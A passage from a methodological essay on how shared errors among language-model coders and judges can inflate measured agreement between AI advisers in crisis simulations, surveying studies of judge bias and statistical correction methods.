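Kim and colleagues also found shared wrong answers on a second leaderboard, which had 349 models and more answer options per question. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both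 got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Their third dataset is closer to coding. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between each model's ratings and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The correlation was similar for pairs from the same company.

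However, the 0.65 is probably higher than the correlation between the models' own errors. Each model's error is measured against the same human rating, so a mistake in that rating appears in every model's error. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, and the models' mistakes were unrelated, the correlation would still be 0.5.

Other researchers have measured shared errors among model judges, usually to estimate how many independent opinions a panel provides. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r̄, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r̄) independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.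 In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better until the researchers accounted for the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models assign labels to texts, which is closer to what a crisis coder does. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no unanimous mistakes. Half of these mistakes came from overusing one label, "contradiction". If model coders overused "threat of force" in the same way, they would agree on wrong labels for crisis memos.

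Judges can also share errors when they work in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors too.

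On all seven sets of texts rated on graded scales, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. The table shows agreement for three of the sets, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large mismatches more than small ones.

| Texts | Between judges | Judges and human ratings | Between human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single replies in dialogues | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
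| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The judges appear to do poorly on the essays, but in the other two rows they matched the human ratings slightly better than individual people did, so noise in the human ratings could explain much of the gap. The judges also gave lower ratings than people, on average, on six of the seven sets. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the judges. Such a difference is closer to a constant offset than to a shared misreading of particular texts.

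These studies compare different coders' errors on the same text, but agreement in a crisis study depends on how errors on one adviser's memo relate to errors on another's memo about the same scenario. Two model coders might both misread a convoluted sentence in M's memo and read N's memo correctly, which would leave k at zero. The evidence therefore shows that a second model coder is a weaker check than it appears, but not that errors on M's and N's memos are correlated.

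### Judges that reward answers like their own

Better evidence on that question comes from judges that grade answers without an answer key. If a judge is wrong about a fact, it will accept every answer that contains the same mistake and reject every answer that contradicts it, so its errors on different models' answers to the same question are related.

Kim and colleagues studied this by having a model judge other models' exam answers against its own. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80, and repeats 12 of the judge's 20 mistakes. The judge marks those 12 as correct and gives it 72%. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80, and repeats six of the judge's mistakes. The judge marks those six as correct but ten correct answers as wrong, and gives it 86%. The gap between the two models shrinks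 from 30 points to 14. In the real data, judges likewise overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favor similar models in general. They measured similarity with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, which has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

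Observed agreement is the average probability that two models give the same answer, calculated in the same way as S₁₂ above. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p̄₁ and p̄₂, and each question has m options, it is

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

Two models that are both 80% accurate on four-option questions would give the same answer about 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually match 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Without this correction, any two good models would look similar because both are usually right.

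Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with answer options and once in free text. They used the answers to the version with options to measure how similar the models were to each other. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. Models that were more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the version with options.

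The judges are all old models, and the effect was generally weaker for the larger ones. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so it's hard to say how strong the effect would be in today's best models. CAPA also can't measure how similar crisis advisers are, because calculating the expected agreement requires knowing which option is correct.

A related bias is self-preference, in which a judge gives higher scores to its own writing. Epstein summarizes a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that this bias is stronger in models that better recognize their own text. Many researchers therefore choose a judge that isn't among the models they are testing. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough if the judge behaves much like one of those models.

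The effect of self-preference on crisis codes is unclear, since placing a memo on a higher rung doesn't mean liking it more. If a coder always rated its own model's memos half a rung too mild, the average difference between advisers would be wrong, but the correlation would be unaffected. A greater danger is that the coder fills gaps in the memos with its own judgment. Suppose the coder is the same model as Adviser M and codes M's memos perfectly because it fills the gaps just as M would have. If it also moves Adviser N's codes a quarter of the way toward M's view, which it shares, a true correlation of 0.30 between the advisers would be measured as 0.55.

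### Does agreement between judges show that they are right?

Researchers often support the use of a model judge by showing that other models give similar scores. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, where ten models read academic papers and listed which factors caused which. A model judge compared each list with the causal diagram in the original paper. Different judges' scores correlated at 0.78 to 0.90 on large samples of these lists. These correlations support the researchers' conclusion that the judges ranked the lists consistently, but they give weaker support to the claim that this consistency "lends credibility to the effectiveness" of the method.

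Two judges' scores can correlate because both reflect real quality or because both contain the same errors, and the correlation alone can't separate the two. Two of the judges correlated at 0.82. The table shows two ways to produce that figure, each dividing the variance of a judge's scores into real quality, error shared with the other judge, and error unique to that judge.

| Real quality | Shared error | Own error | Correlation between judges | Correlation with real quality |
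|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 42% | 40% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.65 |

A high correlation is consistent with either row, whereas a low one would have shown that at least one of the judges was unreliable.

The judges also differed in how generously they scored. Of the pairs compared on large samples, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest correlation, about 0.90, yet their scores were about 0.12 apart on average. (The paper's captions are inconsistent about which scored higher.) That is about half the 0.24 gap between the best and worst of the ten models on the main measure. In a crisis study, a 0.12 gap between coders could determine whether advisers fall above or below a cut-off for predicting war.

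Saklad and colleagues also had better evidence. In a second experiment, they gave the models the names of all the factors, so that a simple program could score the answers without a judge. The best model and the bottom three ranked the same as before. That supports the ranking, although it is fairly easy to rank models as different as Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. They also checked whether the DeepSeek judge favored a DeepSeek model and found no sign of it. The gap between the two judges' scores was nearly the same for that model's answers as for other companies'. However, this judge could consult the original diagram and the source text, so it had less need to rely on its own opinions than a coder with a vague memo would.

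Agreement within a panel may not even show which codes are safest. When Epstein had four models umpire actions in a wargame, the spread of their ratings did not predict which rulings would change under another umpire.

### When the model also runs the game

In a wargame, the same kind of misreading can affect what the advisers write next. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, call one version of this "escalation-through-adjudication", because a language model acting as umpire can determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulation as a result. They argue that nobody should use such games to inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now the games are better suited to exposing the failures of AI advisers. The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often an umpire causes escalation.

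Suppose Orland's player writes "move the destroyers closer", and the umpire decides that Veska's coast guard came under fire. Both players now face a shooting war, and both recommend force in their next memos. A second coder who read those memos would correctly find that they agree. The umpire's decision caused that agreement, but recoding the memos can't remove it because it really is in the texts.

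Many simulations use a single model to describe events to every player. In the 14-day games of Rivera and colleagues, a separate model summarized the consequences of all eight nations' actions after each turn. If that model made events sound more alarming than they were, every nation would have received the same exaggerated account.

Epstein's experiment shows that umpires can matter, but it can't test this mechanism, because the players followed fixed scripts and didn't react to the rulings. One of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often that finding appeared. Swapping one umpire model for another had little effect, which might mean that both ruled sensibly or that they shared habits.

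Others explain the escalation in these games differently. League and Dawson suspect the objectives that designers give the players, while Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose essay League and Dawson discuss, blame training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. Testing Matlin and Riedl's explanation would require changing the umpire while keeping the players and their objectives the same.

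### Would this happen with crisis memos?

Most of the evidence comes from tasks that differ from coding a memo. Judges that mark exam answers without a key have to use their own knowledge, and judges that score quality give an opinion. A coder only has to report what an adviser recommends in a memo it can read. A judge's preference for answers like its own may therefore not carry over to coding. However, exam answers are usually easy to interpret even when they are hard to mark, while a memo's main recommendation can be unclear.

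A sceptic can reply that clear texts leave little room for interpretation. A coder can understand "bomb the port tonight" without having its own view of the crisis. If M and N had both been vague in only four of the 100 crises, instead of 40, the coder's habit would have raised agreement from 50% to just 52%. The formula gives a similar result. If the variance of the coder's errors is only a twentieth of that of the true positions, a correlation of 0.30 rises to just 0.33, even if every error is shared.

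This reply works for some codes. In the NDM Bench write-in test, the two specialists almost always agreed on whether a proposal had any nuclear element, so a model coder would probably have little to fill in there. But they often disagreed about the main proposal, and a coder that had to choose one action from each combined or conditional plan would have had many chances to apply its own preference.

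A coder's errors matter more when the advisers' true positions vary less across scenarios, and cautious models may recommend talks in nearly every crisis. If the true variance is only 0.1, a shared error with a variance of 0.05 raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.53. A coder could then be right about almost every memo and still produce much of the reported agreement in the few crises where the codes differ from "talks".

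## How can a study separate the advisers' agreement from the coder's?

If one coder reads every memo, a high correlation between Advisers M and N could mean that they make similar recommendations, or that the coder fills gaps in both advisers' memos in the same way. A second coder can help distinguish these explanations, as long as both coders read all the memos.

### Coding every memo more than once

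In a crossed design, every coder codes every adviser's memo on every scenario. Take the earlier example in which M's and N's positions have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.30, and each coder's shared and independent errors have a variance of 0.5 each. If two such coders make unrelated errors, the researcher will find these correlations:

| Codes compared | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
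| M and N, same coder | (0.30 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.40 |
| M and N, different coders | 0.30 / 2 | 0.15 |
| M's memos, two coders | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |

The correlation between M and N falls from 0.40 to 0.15 when different coders read them, because one coder's misjudgment of a crisis no longer shifts both codes in the same direction. The 0.15 understates the true correlation because all the coders' errors now act as noise. Dividing 0.15 by 0.50, the correlation between two coders on the same memos, gives the true value of 0.30.

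Two model coders will probably make related errors. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the second correlation becomes 0.30, the third becomes 0.65, and dividing the second by the third gives 0.46. A crossed design can reveal only the errors on which coders differ, so some coders should be people.

With more advisers and coders, a researcher can split the variance of the codes into parts, using a method from educational testing called generalizability theory. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to 350,000 judgments that language models had made of other models' answers. In a crisis study, the parts would have these meanings:

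| Part of the variance | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Some crises draw more force from every adviser |
| Adviser | One adviser recommends more force throughout |
| Adviser × scenario | Advisers differ about particular crises |
| Coder | One coder places all memos higher |
| Adviser × coder | A coder places one adviser's memos higher than other coders do |
| Scenario × coder | A coder shifts all the memos on one crisis (shared coder error) |
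| All three together, plus variation between runs | A coder misreads one memo (independent coder error) |

Anand's formula for the error in comparing two systems has no term for scenario × coder (question × judge in that study). A ranking doesn't need one, because a judge who scores every answer to one question a point too high doesn't change which system ranks higher. But such shifts make the systems appear to agree more than they do, so a crisis researcher measuring agreement can't use a benchmark study's analysis unchanged.

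Adding scenarios doesn't remove shared error either. It narrows the confidence interval around the measured correlation, but that correlation is still wrong. Anand found a similar limit for the adviser × coder part. On questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, a single current judge model couldn't reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions, while five judges could with 30. One judge was enough when it picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

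Each coder should also code each memo several times, because one run isn't enough to tell a coder's consistent misreading of a memo from random variation. Anand used three runs. At first, the service returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the coders look perfectly consistent.

Crossed designs get expensive, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot to find the sources of variance. In one safety test with three judge models, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and differences between judges that varied by response accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing treated each response as a separate item, even when several models had answered the same prompt, so the 16.7%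 isn't an estimate of shared coder error. A crisis study has to record which memos are about the same scenario. A pilot with three advisers, 30 scenarios, four model coders and three runs would need 1,080 codes.

The analysis should treat human coders as a separate group rather than pooling them with AI coders. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for essays, estimating the variance separately for two human raters and seven AI raters.

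### Changing what the coder sees

A researcher who can't run a fully crossed design can recode some of the memos after changing one thing, or add memos whose correct codes are known.

| Check | What it can expose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the adviser's name | Codes that depend on who wrote the memo | The style may still reveal the adviser |
| Rewrite memos in a common style | Codes that depend on tone, length or format | Conditions and hedges may disappear |
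| Withhold the scenario | Gaps that the coder filled from the crisis | The coder may not understand the memo |
| Change the scenario | Codes that follow the crisis instead of the memo | The memo may no longer fit the crisis |
| Plant memos with known positions | The coder's error rates | Planted memos may be easier than real ones |

Hiding the advisers' names is easy and worth doing, but a coder may still treat some advisers differently. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of models judged one another's answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. Familiar wording may partly explain this, because the effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge.

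Their method also separates a judge's bias from the quality of the answers. When they compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they compared different judges on the same answers, both families had a lift of 7.6 points. Similarly, a GPT coder that places GPT's memos lower than Grok's may be right. There is more reason to suspect bias if it places GPT's memos lower than other coders do.

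Rewriting the memos in a common style makes wording less of a clue to who wrote them, but it can introduce the kind of error the researcher is trying to find. If M writes "we may have to fetch the crew", a model might rewrite it as "rescue the crew by force". If the model fills a gap in N's memo in the same way, the rewritten memos will agree, and no later coder can detect the problem. People should therefore compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. A safer first step is to remove headings, bullet points and greetings with a simple program that leaves the sentences unchanged.

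If the advisers agree less when the coder works without the scenario, the coder could be either filling fewer gaps in their memos or misunderstanding more of them. Letting the coder answer "unclear" helps to distinguish these causes, because the memos that switch to "unclear" are the ones for which it needed the scenario. People can then check whether the scenario settled what those memos meant or the coder guessed.

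The researcher can also give the coder the scenario without the memo and ask it to guess the code. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly used baselines that ignored the text. For one set of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same score matched the human labels 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models did. In a crisis study, sensible advisers respond to the crisis too, so a good match between guesses and codes doesn't prove there is a problem. The warning sign, as with the coder's own forecasts of war, is that its errors on real memos lean toward its guesses.

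Changing the scenario tests this more directly. Suppose a memo says "respond firmly", and the coder reads it once with a scenario in which Veska has seized the ship and once with one in which it has also killed three of the crew. If the memo gets a higher rung the second time, the coder is taking the rung from the crisis. Small changes like this work better than using an unrelated crisis, which would look like a mistake. The researcher should leave out phrases such as "respond in kind", whose meaning depends on what happened.

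Shuffling N's finished codes among equally severe crises would show how much of its agreement with M comes from severity alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the average correlation between judges fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty explained little of the correlation. Shuffling can't separate the advisers' agreement from the coder's, because it breaks both the link the advisers create between the two memos and the link the coder creates.

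The researcher knows the correct codes for planted memos in advance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly used 210 short answers with known codes for which of ten checklist elements each contained. The study could therefore count how often a judge accepted a missing element or rejected one that was present.

The researcher can measure shared error by planting two memos on each scenario and choosing each memo's position independently at random. The positions are then uncorrelated except by chance, so any clear correlation in the codes comes from the coder. Some of the memos should be vague, with "unclear" as the correct code, because shared error is most likely on vague memos. Even so, people who write memos to fit a codebook will probably write more clearly than the advisers do, so the test may understate the coder's errors.

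### Correcting the agreement figure

A researcher who knows how often the coder is wrong can try to correct the agreement figure with a formula. Suppose the coder flags 30% of each adviser's memos as escalatory. It flags 90% of the memos that are escalatory (its hit rate) and 10% of those that aren't (its false-alarm rate). If p is the true share of escalatory memos, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.30, so p is 25%.

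The coder flags both memos in 15% of scenarios. Let q be the true share of scenarios in which both memos are escalatory. Exactly one memo is escalatory in 0.50 − 2q of scenarios, and neither is in 0.50 + q. If the coder's errors on the two memos are independent, then

0.15 = 0.81q + 0.09(0.50 − 2q) + 0.01(0.50 + q)

This gives a q of 15.6%. The correlation between the advisers, (q − p²) / (p − p²), rises from 0.29 in the raw codes to 0.50 after the correction.

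Now suppose that the coder's errors are completely shared. In 10% of scenarios it flags both memos whatever they recommend, in another 10% it flags neither, and in the remaining 80% it reads both correctly. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are still 90% and 10%, but now 0.15 = 0.1 + 0.8q, so q is only 6.25%, the rate that two unrelated advisers would produce.

| Assumption about the coder | Both memos escalatory | Correlation between advisers |
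|---|---|---|
| No errors | 15% | 0.29 |
| Independent errors | 15.6% | 0.50 |
| Completely shared errors | 6.25% | 0 |

The coder's output and error rates are the same in the last two rows, so no test on single memos can distinguish those rows. If errors are shared, the standard correction can make the agreement figure less accurate than it would be without correction.

People therefore need to code both advisers' memos on the same scenarios. If a researcher has 1,000 scenarios and draws 10% of each adviser's memos separately, only about ten scenarios will have both memos in the sample. Drawing 10% of the scenarios and taking both memos from each gives 100 pairs for the same amount of work. Different people should code the two memos in a pair, since one person might also fill gaps in both memos with her own view of the crisis.

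### Methods for using the human codes

Prediction-powered inference combines a small sample of human codes with the model coder's many codes. The researcher starts with the coder's result for all the scenarios and adds the average difference in the sample (human code minus coder's code). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the coder.

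For example, suppose the coder flags both memos as escalatory in 15% of 1,000 scenarios. In a random sample of 200 of them, the coder flags both memos in 32 scenarios (16%), while people find both escalatory in 24 (12%). Subtracting this difference of 4 percentage points from 15% gives a corrected share of 11%. If each adviser's true rate is still 25%, their correlation is 0.25. The correction works whether or not the coder's errors are shared across the two memos, because it compares the coder's and people's judgments of each pair as a whole.

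The result is not very precise. If the people and the coder disagree about 12 of the 200 scenarios, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 7% to 15%, and the correlation could be from roughly 0.05 to 0.45. Distinguishing weak from moderate agreement requires many more than 200 pairs.

A poor coder can even make the interval wider than the human codes alone would, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. The solution is to give the coder a weight, λ:

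estimate = λ × (coder's average on the other scenarios) + sample average of (human code − λ × coder's code)

At a weight of 0, the estimate does not use the coder at all, and at a weight of 1 it relies on the coder about as much as the calculation above did. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, so researchers can choose the weight that gives the most precise one.

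Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, works in a similar way but corrects each case separately:

corrected code = predicted code + (R / π) × (human code − predicted code)

The prediction comes from a statistical model that uses the coder's output. R is 1 if people coded the case and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability of choosing that case for human coding. If people code one scenario in 20, each of their corrections counts 20 times. The researcher can then use the corrected codes in a regression, for instance to test whether advisers agree less in more severe crises.

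The method lets people focus on the most important cases. For example, they could code half of the scenarios in which the coder found a nuclear recommendation and 5% of the rest. However, the researcher must know π for every scenario, and it can never be zero.

Egami and colleagues also show that highly accurate labels can still produce unreliable confidence intervals. In one simulation, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a test on detecting misinformation, the model was right 77.6% of the time, and intervals for the share of misinformation almost never contained the true value. After correction with 100 human codes, the intervals contained it 96% of the time. The typical error of the corrected estimates was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human codes alone, so the correction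 mainly made the intervals reliable and did little to reduce the human coding needed.

A third method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the true rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the values that make the human and model codes most probable, while keeping the hit and false-alarm rates within ranges estimated from the human sample. The method adds a small bias but reduces variance, and in their tests it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that allows the coding model's reliability to vary between groups of texts reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

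This method suits a question such as how often M recommends escalation. It is riskier for measuring agreement between advisers because it assumes that the coder's decisions on different texts are independent, the same assumption that led to a correlation of 0.50 above. A researcher could treat each pair as a single case with four possible codes (neither, only M, only N, both), but would then have to estimate 12 error rates for the coder instead of two. The method also currently handles only yes-or-no codes. Either of the other two methods is a better choice for measuring agreement.

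All three methods correct the results toward the human codes, even where those codes are wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range of results when texts are too ambiguous to have a single right code. It also recommends using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. That is a good way to find ambiguous memos, but people should also review some on which the models agree, because models can share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

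### Panels of model coders

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using several smaller judge models from different developers instead of one large one. Their panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on three sets of quiz answers, at less than a seventh of the cost. On the first set, the panel's kappa was 0.76 and GPT-4's was 0.63.

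Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using background knowledge instead of just comparing each answer with the reference answer. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.73, although the same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse. Crisis researchers could try a similar instruction, but they would have to test it on each coder.

Later tests of panels have been less encouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel was right 77.7% of the time on one task, while its best member was right 84.2%. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the right-or-wrong judgments of 32 models were worth only about two independent votes. A panel can still protect a researcher who doesn't know which model is best, but identifying the best model takes human codes, which the study needs anyway.

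The reason for the small gains is that averaging removes only errors that differ between coders. If one coder's errors have variance v, and the errors of two coders have an average covariance of c, the average of m coders has an error variance of

c + (v − c) / m

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, but c stays the same. A panel can therefore overstate agreement between advisers more than a single coder does, as averaging several runs of one coder can. In the example with a true correlation of 0.30, the measured correlation is 0.40 with a single coder and 0.45 with the average of nine coders, if their shared errors correlate at 0.6 and their other errors are unrelated.

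Choosing coders from different companies is sensible but not enough. The errors of the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study had an average correlation of 0.56. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also concludes that mixing model families under the same prompt doesn't make errors independent. Varying the prompt may not help much either, since Hossain and colleagues found on their main dataset that judges with the same prompt style were no more correlated than judges with different styles.

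Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, so more independent errors didn't mean better codes. People may be a better addition. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes on one task, compared with 5.8 for people.

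### What to report

Readers need enough detail to assess the coder as well as the advisers. Many papers that use model judges omit it. In Anand's audit, 91% of papers that used a model judge to compare systems named the model, but only 39% gave its exact version and 20% reported whether the evaluation was repeated. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues that model coding should meet the same reliability standards as human coding, which seems a reasonable minimum.

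Researchers should also report agreement separately under each coding scheme that a reasonable reader might choose, and should decide on those schemes before seeing the results. Averaging across schemes would hide where the advisers agree and where they differ. For example, the two reef memos agree on the highest rung but not on the recommended option, and a president could not learn either fact from a figure of "50% agreement".

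A study of agreement between advisers should publish:

- the complete coding scheme, including worked examples and any changes made after coding began
- the prompts for the advisers and the coders, and what the coders could see of each scenario
- the exact version, settings and dates of use of every model, the number of runs, and whether the service could return stored replies
- the original memos and every coder's codes, including each person's codes before any discussion
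- agreement between people, and between each person and each model coder, for every category
- how the researchers chose the human-coded scenarios, with the probability of choosing each one and the number of complete pairs
- the advisers' agreement when the same coder reads both memos and when different coders do, before and after correction
- the results of any checks with hidden names, changed scenarios or planted memos
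- the advisers' agreement under each reasonable scheme, with a note of any conclusion that holds under only some of them
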